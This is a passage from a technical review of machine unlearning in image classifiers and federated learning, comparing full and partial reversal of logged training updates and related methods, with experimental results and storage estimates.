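Removing one image by full reversal lowered the networks' average accuracy on the other 999 by 40 points, and removing ten left it not far above chance. Accuracy on held-out test images also fell, from 87% to 53% after one image was removed and to 18% after ten, while networks retrained without those images stayed at 87%.

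The small dataset makes this a severe test. With 1,000 images in batches of 32, an epoch has about 32 batches, so one image affects about 3% of updates, three times the share that Graves and colleagues found a network could lose without much harm. On the full MNIST dataset, with the same batch size, one image would affect only one update in 1,875. Becker and Liebig tested the subtraction without repair fine-tuning, so their figures measure the damage before any repair.

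These results fit the formula for shuffled batches, unlike those of the earlier whole-class experiments. Removing ten images should affect over a quarter of the updates, and removing all 100 should affect about 97%, so little of what training added would remain. If the images had been grouped by digit, ten 3s could have been in a single batch, and removing them would have done about as much damage as removing one.

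A second experiment, on 1,000 greyscale images from CIFAR-10, had an even worse result. Removing one image by full reversal reduced accuracy on the retained training images from about 56% to 11%, which is about the level of chance. The networks were weak to begin with, at about 26% on test images. They trained for 200 epochs with batches of 64, so one image affected about 6% of the updates.

Networks retrained without 25 of the 3s still recognised 96% of those images, as expected when most of a class remains. After full reversal, the networks recognised 0% of them, but they also misclassified most of the retained images, so the lower figure does not indicate better forgetting. The drop probably occurred because the affected batches contain more 3s than the others, so subtracting their updates pushes the network away from that digit in particular.

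#### Back towards the untrained network

Becker and Liebig mainly wanted a score for forgetting that needs neither an attack nor a retrained model. They start from the Fisher information, which measures how sensitive a model's predictions are to its parameters. For each target example, they calculate the gradient of the log probability that the model gives to the correct label, then add up the squares of its entries. The efficacy score is 1 divided by the average of these sums over the target examples. Despite its name, a lower score is meant to indicate better forgetting.

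The score is high after training because a network that is almost certain of the right label has a nearly flat loss, so its gradients are tiny and 1 divided by their squares is huge. A network that no longer fits the example has larger gradients and a lower score. Becker and Liebig describe the Fisher information both as the information the parameters carry about the data and as the model's uncertainty about them. This is confusing, because they expect forgetting to reduce the information and increase the uncertainty. They also prove an upper limit for the score that requires only one gradient for the whole target set instead of one per example.

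They tested whether removal always lowers the score and whether a lower score always means a less successful membership inference attack. Retraining largely behaved as they expected, and its scores fell as they removed more images. Fisher forgetting, which adds random noise to the parameters, largely did too, but its scores fell only slightly and its networks still classified every removed image correctly.

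The results of full reversal contradicted both hypotheses. Removing a single image sometimes raised the score. Removing more images lowered it below the trained network's score, but it rose again as the number of removed images grew. Attacks were also more successful, rather than less, when scores were lower.

Becker and Liebig attribute this to the direction in which full reversal moves the parameters. As the developer subtracts more updates, the network approaches its random starting point, and its score approaches that of an untrained network. Retraining starts from the same point but moves to parameters that work well on the retained data. An untrained network contains no information about the 3s but does not have the lowest score, so the score cannot detect this kind of forgetting.

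They conclude that low accuracy on the target data and failed attacks are necessary but not sufficient for successful removal. In their example, a network's developer resets only its final part, which assigns the classes. The network's accuracy collapses, but the earlier layers still hold information about the training data. Their own retrained networks, however, show that low accuracy is not necessary when the target is only part of a class.

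### How much of an update to subtract

This gives a principled reason for partial reversal, because where later training has corrected an update, only part of it is left to remove. Theory also supports removal steps of the right size. In *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2025) studied gradient ascent, which changes the parameters to raise the loss on the target example. They proved that, for linear models and simple two-layer networks, a single step of a suitable size brings the model close to a solution that training on the retained data could have reached. Their proof assumes that the training examples are nearly orthogonal, meaning that they have almost nothing in common and so hardly interfere with one another, whereas images of the same digit overlap a great deal.

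The right removal also depends on the order of training. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, trained copies of the same language models on four datasets in different orders, then applied identical removal procedures to one of the datasets. The copies responded very differently, and most forgot the dataset most slowly when it had come last. For linear models, they proved that gradient ascent on the target data cannot match retraining for every order. Their proof does not cover methods such as full reversal, which prepare for removal during training. Full reversal's log records when each update happened, but the method does not use this information and subtracts old and recent updates alike in full.

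A reversal can account for the later corrections. *Hessian-Free Online Certified Unlearning* (2024) tracks the gap between the trained and the retrained model through every training step. Each batch changes the existing gap, and a batch that contains the target example also adds a new contribution. The developer calculates the accumulated result in advance as a single vector and later adds it to the finished parameters to approximate the retrained model.

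A random mask has no such information, because it picks the entries to subtract by chance. Suppose the developer in the one-parameter example subtracts the recorded update with probability one eighth. Over many attempts, w averages 1.75, the retrained model's value, but no single attempt produces that value. Seven times out of eight w stays at 2.375, and otherwise it falls to −2.625. The average squared distance from the retrained model is 2.73, compared with 0.39 if the developer does nothing.

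The same holds with many parameters. If one random mask selects a share q of the entries of everything to be subtracted, the expected squared distance from the retrained model is

q × (squared distance after full reversal) + (1 − q) × (squared distance before removal)

This always lies between the results of full reversal and of doing nothing, so on average a random mask cannot beat the better of the two on this measure. Drawing a new mask for each recorded update helps because the errors partly cancel over many updates, which brings the result closer to subtracting the same fraction q of each update. But q is still the same for old and recent updates and for steep and flat directions, even though the share of an update that survives differs between them.

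## Correcting or weighting the reversal in federated learning

Researchers in federated learning have tried to do better than a random mask by correcting or scaling the stored updates. In federated learning, several participants train one model together without sharing their data. Hospitals, for instance, could train a diagnostic model this way and keep their patients' scans to themselves. In each round, a central server sends out the current model, and each participant trains it briefly on its own data and sends back the resulting change in the parameters. The server averages these updates and adds the average to the model:

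w_new = w_old + (U₁ + U₂ + … + U_N) / N

Here U₁ is the first participant's update and N is the number of participants. The server receives every update, so it can keep them all.

In federated learning, each participant's updates come only from its own data, so the server can subtract them without also subtracting what the others contributed in the same rounds. This makes it easier to remove everything that one participant contributed. But each participant starts every round from a model that all of them have shaped, so later updates still depend on earlier ones. If a participant wants to remove only some of its examples, its updates again mix target and retained data. *Federated Unlearning with Gradient Descent and Conflict Mitigation* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) points out that nobody knows during training which examples those will be, so keeping separate records for them is impractical.

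The stored updates are also a privacy risk. *Model Inversion Attack against Federated Unlearning* (2025) describes an attack in which the server uses these updates and the difference between the models before and after removal to recover information about the deleted data.

### Subtracting everything and repairing by distillation

Wu, Zhu and Mitra (2022), in *Federated Unlearning with Knowledge Distillation*, apply full reversal to a participant. The server subtracts the participant's share of every round:

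w_reversed = w_final − (sum of the participant's updates) / N

The formula treats the departing participant as if it had stayed in the group but sent only zeros. Averaging over the other N − 1 participants instead would enlarge all their updates, even in rounds where the departing participant changed almost nothing. Wu and colleagues chose to use zeros because this causes less error in later rounds. They know of no way to calculate the remaining error without retraining.

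The server repairs the damage by knowledge distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another's outputs. It runs the original model on unlabelled data and trains the reversed model to give the same class probabilities. These probabilities carry more information than a label, because they may show, for example, that a handwritten 7 looks a little like a 1 or a 9. The server has to store every participant's updates and needs some unlabelled data, but the participants do not need to do anything, which is useful if they have already deleted their training data.

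To test the removal, Wu and colleagues planted a backdoor. The target participant added a small pattern to some of its images and gave them a wrong label, so the trained model misclassified images with that pattern. If removal works, the pattern should stop having this effect. Each cell gives accuracy on normal images, then the backdoor's success rate:

| Model | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB (traffic signs) |
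|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.0% / 99.7% | 80.8% / 99.4% | 93.0% / 100% |
| After subtraction | 52.2% / 0% | 10.0% / 0% | 3.9% / 0% |
| After distillation | 97.7% / 0% | 78.8% / 6.4% | 92.1% / 0% |
| Retrained | 98.2% / 0% | 79.5% / 7.0% | 92.7% / 0% |

On CIFAR-10, subtracting the updates of one participant in ten left the model no better than chance. Mixed batches cannot explain this, because the server subtracted only that participant's updates. The damage also grew with the length of training, which is what overshoot would produce. *Subspace based Federated Unlearning* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2023) tried the same subtraction on MNIST at different stages of training. Accuracy after the subtraction was 97% early in training and 66% later on.

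Distillation restored the accuracy, but the backdoor test is weak evidence of whether it also restored other traces of the target data. The reversed model learns to imitate the original model, which was trained on that data. The backdoor does not transfer because the unlabelled images do not contain the pattern, but anything the original model learned about ordinary images from the target data could still transfer.

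### Recomputing the old updates

Liu, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Federated Unlearning*, proposed FedEraser, which rebuilds the model instead of subtracting from it. The server goes back to the starting parameters and works through the stored rounds again without the target participant. In each round, the remaining participants train briefly on the rebuilt model, and the server combines the direction of their new updates with the size of their old ones:

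corrected update = size of old update × (new update / size of new update)

The size of an update is its length as a vector, so dividing the new update by its size leaves only its direction.

The one-parameter model that trained on 10 and then on three 2s shows why this helps. Suppose the 10 came from the target participant and the 2s from the others. The stored updates from the 2s are −1.5, −0.75 and −0.375, all negative because the 10 had pushed w above 2. Adding them to the starting value of 0 gives −2.625, the same result as full reversal. FedEraser checks the direction of each update. From 0, a 2 pulls w upwards, so the first two corrected updates are +1.5 and +0.75, which take w to 2.25. This is above 2, so the third update stays at −0.375. The final value of w is 1.875, close to the retrained value of 1.75.

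Liu and colleagues tested FedEraser with 20 participants. They expected it to take a quarter of the time needed for retraining, because the server stored updates from every second round and the participants did half the usual local training. On CIFAR-10 it took 751 seconds, against 3,010 for retraining, and reached 56.2% accuracy on test images, about half a point less than the retrained model. Adding up the old updates without correcting them took a fraction of a second but reached only 40.8%. This method used the same stored rounds and update sizes as FedEraser, so the 15-point gap is the accuracy lost by keeping the old directions.

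FedEraser is a shortened form of retraining, not a partial reversal. The target data can influence the rebuilt model only through the sizes of the other participants' old updates. FedEraser's main drawback is that those participants must still be available and have their data. It also requires storage for old updates, though this can be reduced. *A Survey on Federated Unlearning* (2023) describes FRU, a related method for recommendation systems, in which the server stores only the important updates.

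The similarly named *FedRecover* (2022) leaves most of the recomputation to the server. It corrects each stored gradient for the change in the model:

corrected gradient = old gradient + H × (rebuilt parameters − original parameters)

H is an estimate of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. In the one-parameter example, H is 1 and the correction gives exactly 1.75. In a real network the estimate is imperfect, so the participants calculate exact updates in the first and last rounds and at regular intervals in between. The server must store each round's global model as well as the updates.

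### Subtracting a weighted sum

*FedRecovery* (2023) is the only one of these methods that is a partial reversal in the strict sense. The server scales the target participant's recorded contributions, subtracts them, and adds random noise:

w_new = w_final − (p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + … + p_T r_T) + noise

Here r_t is a gradient residual that represents the participant's effect in round t, and p_t is its weight. The noise is meant to hide any remaining difference, making the result statistically indistinguishable from a retrained model. The server needs a record of past gradients, but the model needs no further training.

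Pan and colleagues tested the method with a backdoor on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. Each of the ten participants had images from half the classes. The backdoor's success rate fell only from 95.7% to 69.3%, whereas in a retrained model it was 0.2%. The method aims to produce a model indistinguishable from a retrained one, so a gap this large means it failed in this test. On CIFAR-10, with the data divided in the same way, the backdoor's success rate fell much further, from 75.4% to 10.2%, but accuracy for the remaining participants also fell, from 65.8% to 47.6%.

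### Avoiding directions that matter to the others

Li and colleagues' method, subspace-based federated unlearning (SFU), limits the direction of the removal step instead of its size. It uses no stored updates. The target participant performs gradient ascent on its own data and sends the resulting change, g, to the server. The server then takes out the part of g that would affect the other participants most:

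w_new = w_final − (g − g̃)

Subtracting g raises the loss on the target data. To find g̃, each remaining participant runs some of its examples through the network and records the inputs to every layer. The server combines these records, finds the main directions in which the inputs vary, and projects g onto them. If a layer's weights change by D, its output for an input x changes by Dx, which is zero if D is perpendicular to x. So once g̃ is removed from g, subtracting the rest should barely change the outputs on the other participants' data.

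SFU resembles a mask, but it filters combinations of parameters instead of individual ones. Its g is a new gradient rather than a recorded update, so SFU is not a partial reversal. *Machine Unlearning in Low-Dimensional Feature Subspace* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea outside federated learning. A projection inserted near the end of the network keeps the features typical of retained data and suppresses those typical of target data. The original parameters do not change, so anyone who can remove the projection recovers the original network.

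SFU worked well in some of Li and colleagues' tests. On CIFAR-100, it lowered a small convolutional network's accuracy from 37.5% to 36.3% and cut the backdoor's success rate from 97.8% to 0%. Simply subtracting the stored updates reduced the same network's accuracy to 2.5%. But on CIFAR-10, SFU reduced the accuracy of a version of ResNet18 from 76.1% to 44.6%, about as low as plain subtraction did.

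Pan and colleagues criticise SFU because it protects only the examples that the participants sample, and because sending the layer inputs to the server endangers privacy. Li and colleagues multiply the inputs by random factors to disguise them, but Pan and colleagues say that an attacker can easily recover the original data.

Their own method, FedOSD, works with gradients instead. In each round, the server looks for the direction that best removes the target data while being perpendicular to the gradient of every remaining participant. With ten participants, the direction must be perpendicular to only nine gradients, and the model has a very large number of parameters, so many such directions exist. A small step in one of them hardly changes the other participants' losses. On MNIST, with two digits per participant, FedOSD lowered accuracy from 96.3% to 92.4%. The weighted subtraction of *FedRecovery*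 lowered it to 71.6%, and its removal step conflicted with three of the nine gradients.

FedOSD also replaces gradient ascent, which can keep increasing the usual loss without limit. The target participant instead minimises −log(1 − p/2), where p is the probability the model gives the example's label. This loss reaches its minimum of zero when p is zero.

### Repair can bring the data back

Most of these methods need repair training by the remaining participants, and Pan and colleagues found that this training can undo the removal. The table gives their results on Fashion-MNIST, again with half the classes assigned to each participant. Each cell shows accuracy for the remaining participants, then the backdoor's success rate. Halimi, Kadhe and colleagues (2022) introduced the projected ascent method in another paper titled *Federated Unlearning*. The target participant reverses its own learning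 but keeps the parameters within a set distance of a model based on the others' local models.

| Method | After removal | After repair training |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted subtraction (FedRecovery) | 82.3% / 69.3% | 87.6% / 87.3% |
| SFU | 21.8% / 19.8% | 84.6% / 56.3% |
| Projected ascent | 17.8% / 0% | 87.5% / 74.5% |
| FedOSD | 80.6% / 0% | 87.4% / 2.1% |

The original model had an accuracy of 86.9% and a backdoor success rate of 95.7%. FedEraser, which needs no repair, reached 81.0% and 1.1%.

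After projected ascent, the backdoor seemed completely gone, but repair training brought most of it back. The remaining participants had no images with the backdoor pattern, so the model could not have relearned it from their data, and some trace must have survived in the parameters. Pan and colleagues explain that many removal methods leave the model close to the original, and repair training then moves it back to where it was. Li and colleagues saw a milder case in their CIFAR-100 test of SFU, where ten rounds of repair raised the backdoor's success rate from 0% to 14.4%.

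FedOSD prevents this by removing the part of each repair gradient that would move the model back towards the original. After repair, the success rate was 24.4% without this safeguard and 2.1% with it. This also matters for partial reversal, because subtracting less of an update leaves the network closer to the original. Target accuracy that is low before repair fine-tuning may therefore rise again afterwards.

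### Newer methods without stored updates

More recent methods avoid the burden and privacy risk of keeping a log. *FedQUIT* (2024) uses distillation to remove the departing participant's contribution rather than to repair the model afterward. The participant trains the model on its own data for one round, with a teacher derived from the current model. *Federated Unlearning Made Practical* (Mora, Mazzocca and colleagues, 2025) reverses the sign of participants' updates, which requires neither stored updates nor a public dataset.

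*NoT* (2025) goes further and does not need the target data either. The server multiplies all the parameters in one or more chosen layers by −1, and the remaining participants then train the model on retained data for a few rounds. The layers of a trained network depend on one another, so flipping one disrupts the whole network and makes it change quickly during this training. The flipped layer is still useful because, with some activation functions such as the hyperbolic tangent, the next layer can cancel the flip exactly by changing its own parameters. This should make recovery fast.

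For a small network on CIFAR-10, *NoT* estimates that forgetting takes at least about 2.3 trillion operations with the flip, and about 151 trillion with continued training alone. These rough theoretical estimates are intended only to give the order of magnitude.

This method flips layers instead of reversing past training. Flipping the same layers again would restore the original network exactly, so the flip itself removes no information, and all the forgetting must come from the training afterwards.

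## Partial amnesiac unlearning: the algorithm

Like the 2020 method, Gogineni and Nadimi's method logs training updates, but it stores only part of each one. The developer has no record of the rest to subtract, so it stays in the network permanently. They posted the first version of their paper in March 2024. The October 2025 version, in the Journal of Machine Learning Research, adds pseudocode and tests on more datasets and larger networks.

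### What the developer stores and subtracts

Training itself does not change. For each batch, the developer calculates the update and applies all of it to the network. Before saving the update, the developer multiplies each layer's part of it by a mask, a grid of zeros and ones with the same shape as the layer:

stored update for layer l = P_l ⊙ Δ_l

Here Δ_l is the change that the batch made to layer l, P_l is the mask, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. A 1 in the mask keeps an entry and a 0 sets it to zero. The share of zeros is the layer's sparsity. The developer then rejoins the layers and saves the result with its epoch and batch number.

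When a removal request arrives, the developer looks up the affected batches and subtracts what the log holds for them:

w_new = w_final − (sum of the stored updates from all affected batches, over all epochs)

If every mask contains only ones, the algorithm reverses the recorded updates in full. Gogineni and Nadimi call the masking "pruning", a word that usually means deleting weights from a network to make it smaller. Here it means deleting values from the log of updates, so more pruning undoes less of the recorded training.

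A tiny network with four weights in its first layer and two in its second shows the steps. One batch contained a target example. The sparsity is 75% in the first layer and 50% in the second, so the masks keep one entry in each:

| Weight | After training | Update from affected batch | Mask | After partial reversal | After full reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, a | 0.19 | +0.08 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
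| Layer 1, b | −0.18 | −0.02 | 0 | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Layer 1, c | 0.33 | +0.04 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Layer 1, d | −0.01 | −0.06 | 0 | −0.01 | 0.05 |
| Layer 2, e | 0.45 | −0.20 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Layer 2, f | −0.25 | +0.30 | 1 | −0.55 | −0.55 |

For this batch, the log contains only +0.04 and +0.30, along with their positions. Weights c and f end up with the same values that full reversal would give them, and the other four weights do not change.

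Each entry the mask keeps mixes the contributions of every example in the batch, so the mask does not separate target data from retained data. On average, a random mask leaves in place the same share of both. Gogineni and Nadimi argue that subtracting only part of each update erases the target data while preserving what the network learned from the retained data. If this happens, something other than the mask must be the reason, such as a high concentration of target examples in the affected batches.

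The formula also assumes that each batch contains the same examples in every epoch, because it uses one list of affected batch numbers for the whole of training. Developers usually reshuffle the data between epochs, so they would need a separate list for each epoch, as in Becker and Liebig's version of the full-reversal formula.

### The layer schedule

The sparsity falls from the first layer to the last. Gogineni and Nadimi give the example of leaving out 90% of the entries in the early layers and 40% to 50% in the final fully connected layers. They reason that early layers learn simple features that many classes share, such as edges, while later layers learn what distinguishes one class from another. Subtracting little from the early layers should therefore protect the retained classes, and subtracting more from the later ones should remove the target class.

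This reasoning is plausible but does not determine which schedule is best. Gogineni and Nadimi also add masks to two methods that train the network further on the target data. Using the same account of the layers, they again recommend changing few entries in the early layers and more in the later ones for gradient ascent. For relabelling they recommend the opposite, because wrong labels could distort what the later layers have learned about the retained classes. They do not compare their schedule for partial reversal with one that has the same overall sparsity in every layer, so its benefit is untested.

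How much of the whole update the developer leaves out also depends on the sizes of the layers, which differ greatly. In ResNet18, the first nine of 18 layers hold about 6% of the weights and the last five hold about 75%, so an even decline from 90% in the first layer to 50% in the last would leave out only about 58% of all entries. In the two-layer network that Gogineni and Nadimi used for MNIST, nearly all the weights are in the first layer, so the same two percentages would leave out almost 90%. Gogineni and Nadimi do not list the sparsity of each layer for each network, which anyone repeating the experiments would need.

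A developer who stores only masked updates must also choose the sparsity before training, without knowing what data people will ask to remove. Gogineni and Nadimi looked for the highest sparsity at which target accuracy still fell to zero, but this search requires the target data and either complete updates or several training runs. If the sparsity is too high, the log cannot remove the data, and the missing entries cannot be recovered. Lower sparsity is safer because the developer can always subtract less than the log holds.

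### Random, magnitude-based and global masks

Gogineni and Nadimi tried three ways of choosing the entries to store. A random mask picks entries at random within each layer. A magnitude-based mask keeps the entries with the largest absolute values in each layer. A global mask ranks the entries of all layers together and keeps the largest, so the share kept can differ between layers.

In the tiny network above, a magnitude-based mask would store +0.08 and +0.30. A global mask that also stores two entries would choose −0.20 and +0.30, both in the second layer, so it would reverse that layer completely and leave the first unchanged. Gogineni and Nadimi object to global masks because some layers may lose far more than others.

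In Gogineni and Nadimi's experiments, random masks preserved retained accuracy best. Keeping the largest values is a standard way to compress a network because it preserves the important ones. In partial reversal, however, a magnitude-based mask selects the largest stored values for removal, which undoes the largest changes that training made. Gogineni and Nadimi argue that these changes include features the retained classes depend on, and that even at 90% sparsity the mask selects the most important of these features in the early layers.

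Another, simpler explanation is that a magnitude-based mask subtracts more. In *Understanding Top-k Sparsification in Distributed Deep Learning*, Shi, Chu and colleagues (2019) measured gradients in several kinds of network and found that the entries follow a bell-shaped distribution, with most close to zero. A few large entries therefore make up much of a gradient's size. The table shows how much of an update's squared length each mask subtracts. The minimum in the third column follows from a bound that Shi and colleagues proved for bell-shaped distributions, under a further condition on their shape. The last column is for normally distributed entries.

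| Share of entries subtracted | Random mask (average) | Largest entries (minimum) | Largest entries (normal distribution) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 19% | 44% |
| 25% | 25% | 44% | 72% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 93% |

A random mask would need 44% of the entries to subtract as much as a magnitude-based mask does with 10%. Comparing the two at equal sparsity therefore compares a weak removal with a strong one. A fairer test would set each mask's sparsity so that it just brings target accuracy to zero, and then compare retained accuracy. Gogineni and Nadimi report the highest workable sparsity only for random masks.

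The size of this effect depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into updates. Shi and colleagues used gradient descent with momentum, which adds a running total of past gradients to each step. Gogineni and Nadimi do not name their optimiser, but their learning rates, from 0.001 down to 0.0001, are typical of Adam. Adam scales each parameter's step by the usual size of its gradients. This makes updates more even in size, so choosing the largest entries would make less difference.

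### One mask or a new one for every batch

It is unclear whether the developer draws a random mask once or draws a new one for every batch. In the formula, the mask P_l has a layer number but no epoch or batch number, which suggests one fixed mask per layer. Gogineni and Nadimi give the masks in their other two methods an epoch number because those masks change from epoch to epoch. But the pseudocode in the journal version constructs P_l inside the loop over batches, which suggests a new mask each time. A magnitude-based mask must also change with every batch to pick the largest entries of each update, so a new mask per batch is more likely. The journal's page for the paper does not link to any code that could confirm this.

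Whether the developer draws a new mask for every batch or keeps one fixed affects how much of each parameter's change is undone. Suppose the affected batches changed one parameter eight times, by +0.01 each time, and the sparsity is 75%. With a new mask for every batch, the developer subtracts two of the eight changes on average, for a total of 0.02. With a fixed mask, there is a one-in-four chance of subtracting all eight and a three-in-four chance of subtracting none. The average is still 0.02, but a quarter of the parameters lose all their changes from the affected batches and the rest keep all of theirs.

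With new masks, many masked updates add up to roughly a scaled-down full reversal. If q is the share of entries subtracted and n is the number of equal updates to a parameter, the random error is typically

√((1 − q) / (q × n))

as a fraction of the average amount subtracted. Eight epochs of CIFAR-10 in batches of 128 make 3,128 updates. If all of them are affected and q is 25%, the error is about 3%, so the masks do almost the same as multiplying every update by 0.25. For a single image, which affects only eight updates, the error is about 61%.

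This calculation assumes that the updates all push the parameter in the same direction. But many updates cancel out, which makes their sum small without reducing the random error. If their directions are random, the error is typically about 1.7 times the intended amount, however many updates there are, so random masks mostly add noise to such parameters.

#### Why outputs may change less than parameters

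The noise may matter less for the network's outputs, because each output adds up the effects of many parameters. The evidence comes from work on compressing fine-tuned language models. *Language Models are Super Mario* (2023) introduced DARE, a method that sets a random share p of the parameter changes from fine-tuning to zero and divides the rest by 1 − p. Without the division, the average effect of those changes on a layer's output would shrink to 1 − p of its original size. Partial reversal doesn't rescale in this way, so at 75% sparsity its average effect on a layer's output is a quarter of that of full reversal.

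DARE uses one random mask, and the errors still largely cancelled. After dropping 90% of the entries and rescaling the rest, the outputs of each layer in a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters had a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the originals, where 1 means the same direction. Without rescaling, the similarity fell to about 0.68. *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models* (2024) explains the cancellation by the law of large numbers, which keeps a sum of very many random terms close to its expected value. A fixed mask in partial reversal might therefore also act on the outputs much like a scale factor, even though it treats individual parameters unequally.

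However, DARE works only if the changes are small. *Language Models are Super Mario* also compared a coding model's parameters with those of a more distant base model, and many of the differences exceeded 0.01. Dropping 10% of these differences cut the model's score on a programming test from 63.4% to zero. *DARE the Extreme* (Deng, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) points out that when the mask is drawn only once, errors can be large even if the average effect is the right size. It proves a bound on the error that grows with the size of the changes, and finds that choosing entries by importance can beat choosing at random when the changes are large. Fine-tuning usually changes a network much less than training it from random parameters does, so it is uncertain whether the errors would cancel as well in Gogineni and Nadimi's networks, which are also far smaller than most of these language models.

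#### When every batch contains the target class

When a request affects practically every batch, as one covering a tenth of the data does with shuffled batches of 128, full reversal returns the whole network to its random starting point. A fixed mask would return only the chosen parameters to their starting values. New masks would move every layer part of the way back, leaving roughly 90% of the effect of training in the early layers and about half in the last ones.

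Neither result depends on which class the developer wants to remove, so a request to remove cats would produce the same network as a request to remove ships. Partial reversal can single out a class only if some batches contain none of it, which in practice means the developer has to group the data. *To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair* (2023), a study of how unlearning affects fairness, mentions grouping for full reversal, where a developer who knows which examples people are more likely to ask to delete can put them in the same batches. Gogineni and Nadimi do not say how they formed their batches.

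### Biases and normalisation layers

A layer usually has weights, which multiply its inputs, and biases, which it adds to its outputs. Gogineni and Nadimi write that they masked only the weights, "leaving bias parameters untouched". This most likely means that the mask does not apply to biases, so the developer stores and subtracts the bias updates in full. But it could also mean that the removal does not change the biases at all.

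The difference is negligible for storage, because only 236 of the 61,706 parameters in LeNet-5, a small network for recognising digits, are biases. It could matter more for forgetting, because the last layer has one bias for each class, which raises or lowers that class's score for every input. If the affected batches consist mainly of 3s, their updates will tend to raise the bias for 3. Subtracting these updates in full makes the network less likely to output "3" for any image, even if its weights still hold everything it learned about that digit. Some of the fall in target accuracy could then come from the biases alone, and repeating the removal with the biases fixed would show how much.

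Standard ResNets contain normalisation layers, which rescale their inputs using running averages collected during training. Gradient descent does not adjust these averages, so a log of parameter updates does not include them. Unless the developer recalculates them after removal, they still describe the earlier network and include the target data's contribution. Gogineni and Nadimi do not mention how they handled these averages.

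### What "slower removal" can mean

Gogineni and Nadimi report that full reversal erases the target data "within 2 to 3 epochs" and that partial reversal takes "slightly longer" ("a few more epochs" in the preprint). These epoch counts are puzzling because the removal formula is a single sum. Graves and colleagues call full reversal a "single-step method", and the later epochs in their graphs are repair fine-tuning. Gogineni and Nadimi say they used no fine-tuning and no retained data during removal, so their epochs must be something other than repair fine-tuning.

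In their graphs, training runs for eight epochs, a dashed line marks the removal request, and the axis continues to epoch 16. This would fit a removal that subtracts the logged updates one training epoch at a time, taking eight steps in all. "Within 2 to 3 epochs" would then mean that target accuracy reached zero after the developer had subtracted two or three epochs' worth of affected updates. The pseudocode allows this, since it goes through the stored updates one by one. But Gogineni and Nadimi do not say that removal worked this way, or whether it began with the oldest or the newest updates.

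On this reading, partial reversal is slower because each step subtracts less. If the epochs contributed equally, all eight steps at 75% sparsity subtract about as much as two steps of full reversal, so partial reversal should need about four times as many steps. That is more than "slightly longer" suggests. But the epochs are unlikely to have contributed equally, and some of the networks needed a lower sparsity.

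Removing data in stages leads to the same parameters as removing it all at once, as Becker and Liebig note for full reversal, because the order of subtraction does not change the result. The result does depend on whether the developer goes through the whole log. If Gogineni and Nadimi stopped as soon as target accuracy reached zero, most of the affected updates could have stayed in the networks after full reversal. That would help to explain why their MNIST networks still recognised more than half of the retained digits.

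Another possibility is that the wording comes from their versions of relabelling and gradient ascent, which do run for several epochs. The idea of changing only some entries at each step comes from signal processing, where adaptive filters keep adjusting their coefficients to follow a signal. *Variants of Partial Update Augmented CLMS Algorithm and Their Performance Analysis* (2020) explains that each step of a partial-update filter adjusts only one subset of the coefficients, chosen in rotation or at random. This saves computation but slows learning in proportion to the number of subsets, a drawback that *Adaptive Combination of l0 LMS Adaptive Filters for Sparse System Identification* (2016) tries to reduce by making the subsets unequal. Such a filter eventually updates every coefficient, but partial reversal never changes the entries that the mask leaves out, so running it for longer would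 not make the removal more complete.

Partial reversal takes no more computation than full reversal, even though it is described as "slower". Both methods only subtract stored numbers, and partial reversal subtracts fewer of them.

### How much storage the log needs

A full log holds one copy of every parameter for every batch. ResNet18 has about 11.2 million parameters, which take up about 45 megabytes at the usual four bytes each. Eight epochs of CIFAR-10 in batches of 128 produce 3,128 updates, so the log takes up about 140 gigabytes. The training images take up only about 0.15 gigabytes. Gogineni and Nadimi report that masking reduces storage by 75% on average, which would shrink this log to 35 gigabytes.

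The same calculation for three of the combinations they tested, taking the parameter count for LeNet-5 from Shi and colleagues, gives:

| Network and dataset | Parameters | Updates in 8 epochs | Full log | Log at 75% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, MNIST | 61,706 | 3,752 | 0.93 GB | 0.23 GB |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 11.2 million | 3,128 | 140 GB | 35 GB |
| ViT-Large, OrganAMNIST (medical scans) | about 300 million | 2,168 | 2.6 TB | 0.65 TB |

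These figures leave out the space needed to record which entries the mask kept. *Regularized Top-k* (2025) notes the same problem in distributed training, where computers send each other masked gradients and each value needs an index to mark its position. With four-byte indices, the ResNet18 log would double from 35 to 70 gigabytes. At this sparsity, a grid with one bit per parameter takes less space, adding only about 4.4 gigabytes. A fixed mask adds almost nothing, because the developer stores it once. A random mask that changes with every batch also adds almost nothing if the developer saves the random number generator's seed and recreates the mask later. A magnitude-based mask depends on the update itself, so the developer has to store its positions.

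The overhead can be considerable. When Deng, Zhao and colleagues dropped 99% of the changes that fine-tuning had made to the language model BERT, the file shrank from 417.7 to 11.4 megabytes, whereas 1% of the original would have been 4.2 megabytes.

*Revisiting the Past* (2025), which proposes a removal method for language models, calls amnesiac unlearning impractical for them because of the storage it requires and the need to plan ahead. Foster and colleagues raised the same two objections. Masks reduce the storage but not the need to plan ahead.

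Adding up the updates can save more space than masking them. If each batch contains the same examples in every epoch, the developer always subtracts that batch's updates together and needs to store only their total. *To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair* describes full reversal in this form. For ResNet18, this reduces the full log from 140 to 17.5 gigabytes, half the size of a log masked at 75% sparsity, without leaving out any entries. A fixed mask could reduce it further, to about 4.4 gigabytes. A mask that changes with every batch would save little more, because after eight epochs about 90% of the parameters would have been selected at least once and would have to be included in the total.

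## What the experiments on partial reversal found

In Gogineni and Nadimi's experiments, partial reversal reduced target accuracy to zero and left retained accuracy, on average, a little over 2 points below that of a retrained model. Full reversal without repair left most of the networks barely usable. However, some retained classes lost far more accuracy than average under partial reversal, and the experiments cannot show how much of its advantage comes from the masks.

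### The tests

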